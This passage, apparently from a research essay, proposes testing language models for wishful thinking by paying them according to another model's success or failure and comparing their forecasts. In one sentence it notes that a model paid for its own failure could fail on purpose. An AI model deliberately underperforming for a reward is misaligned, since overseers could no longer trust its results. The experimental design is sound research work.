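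The experimenters could also test for wishful thinking by telling a model that it will earn money if the other model succeeds, or that it will earn money if the other model fails. The payment has to depend on the other model's result because a model paid for its own failure could fail on purpose, and an accurate forecast would take that into account. If the model's forecasts of the other model's success are higher when it is paid for that success, something like a preference is influencing them. Even then, the model might only be imitating people, who often predict a win for the team they have bet on. A spectator model trained on their writing would do the same.
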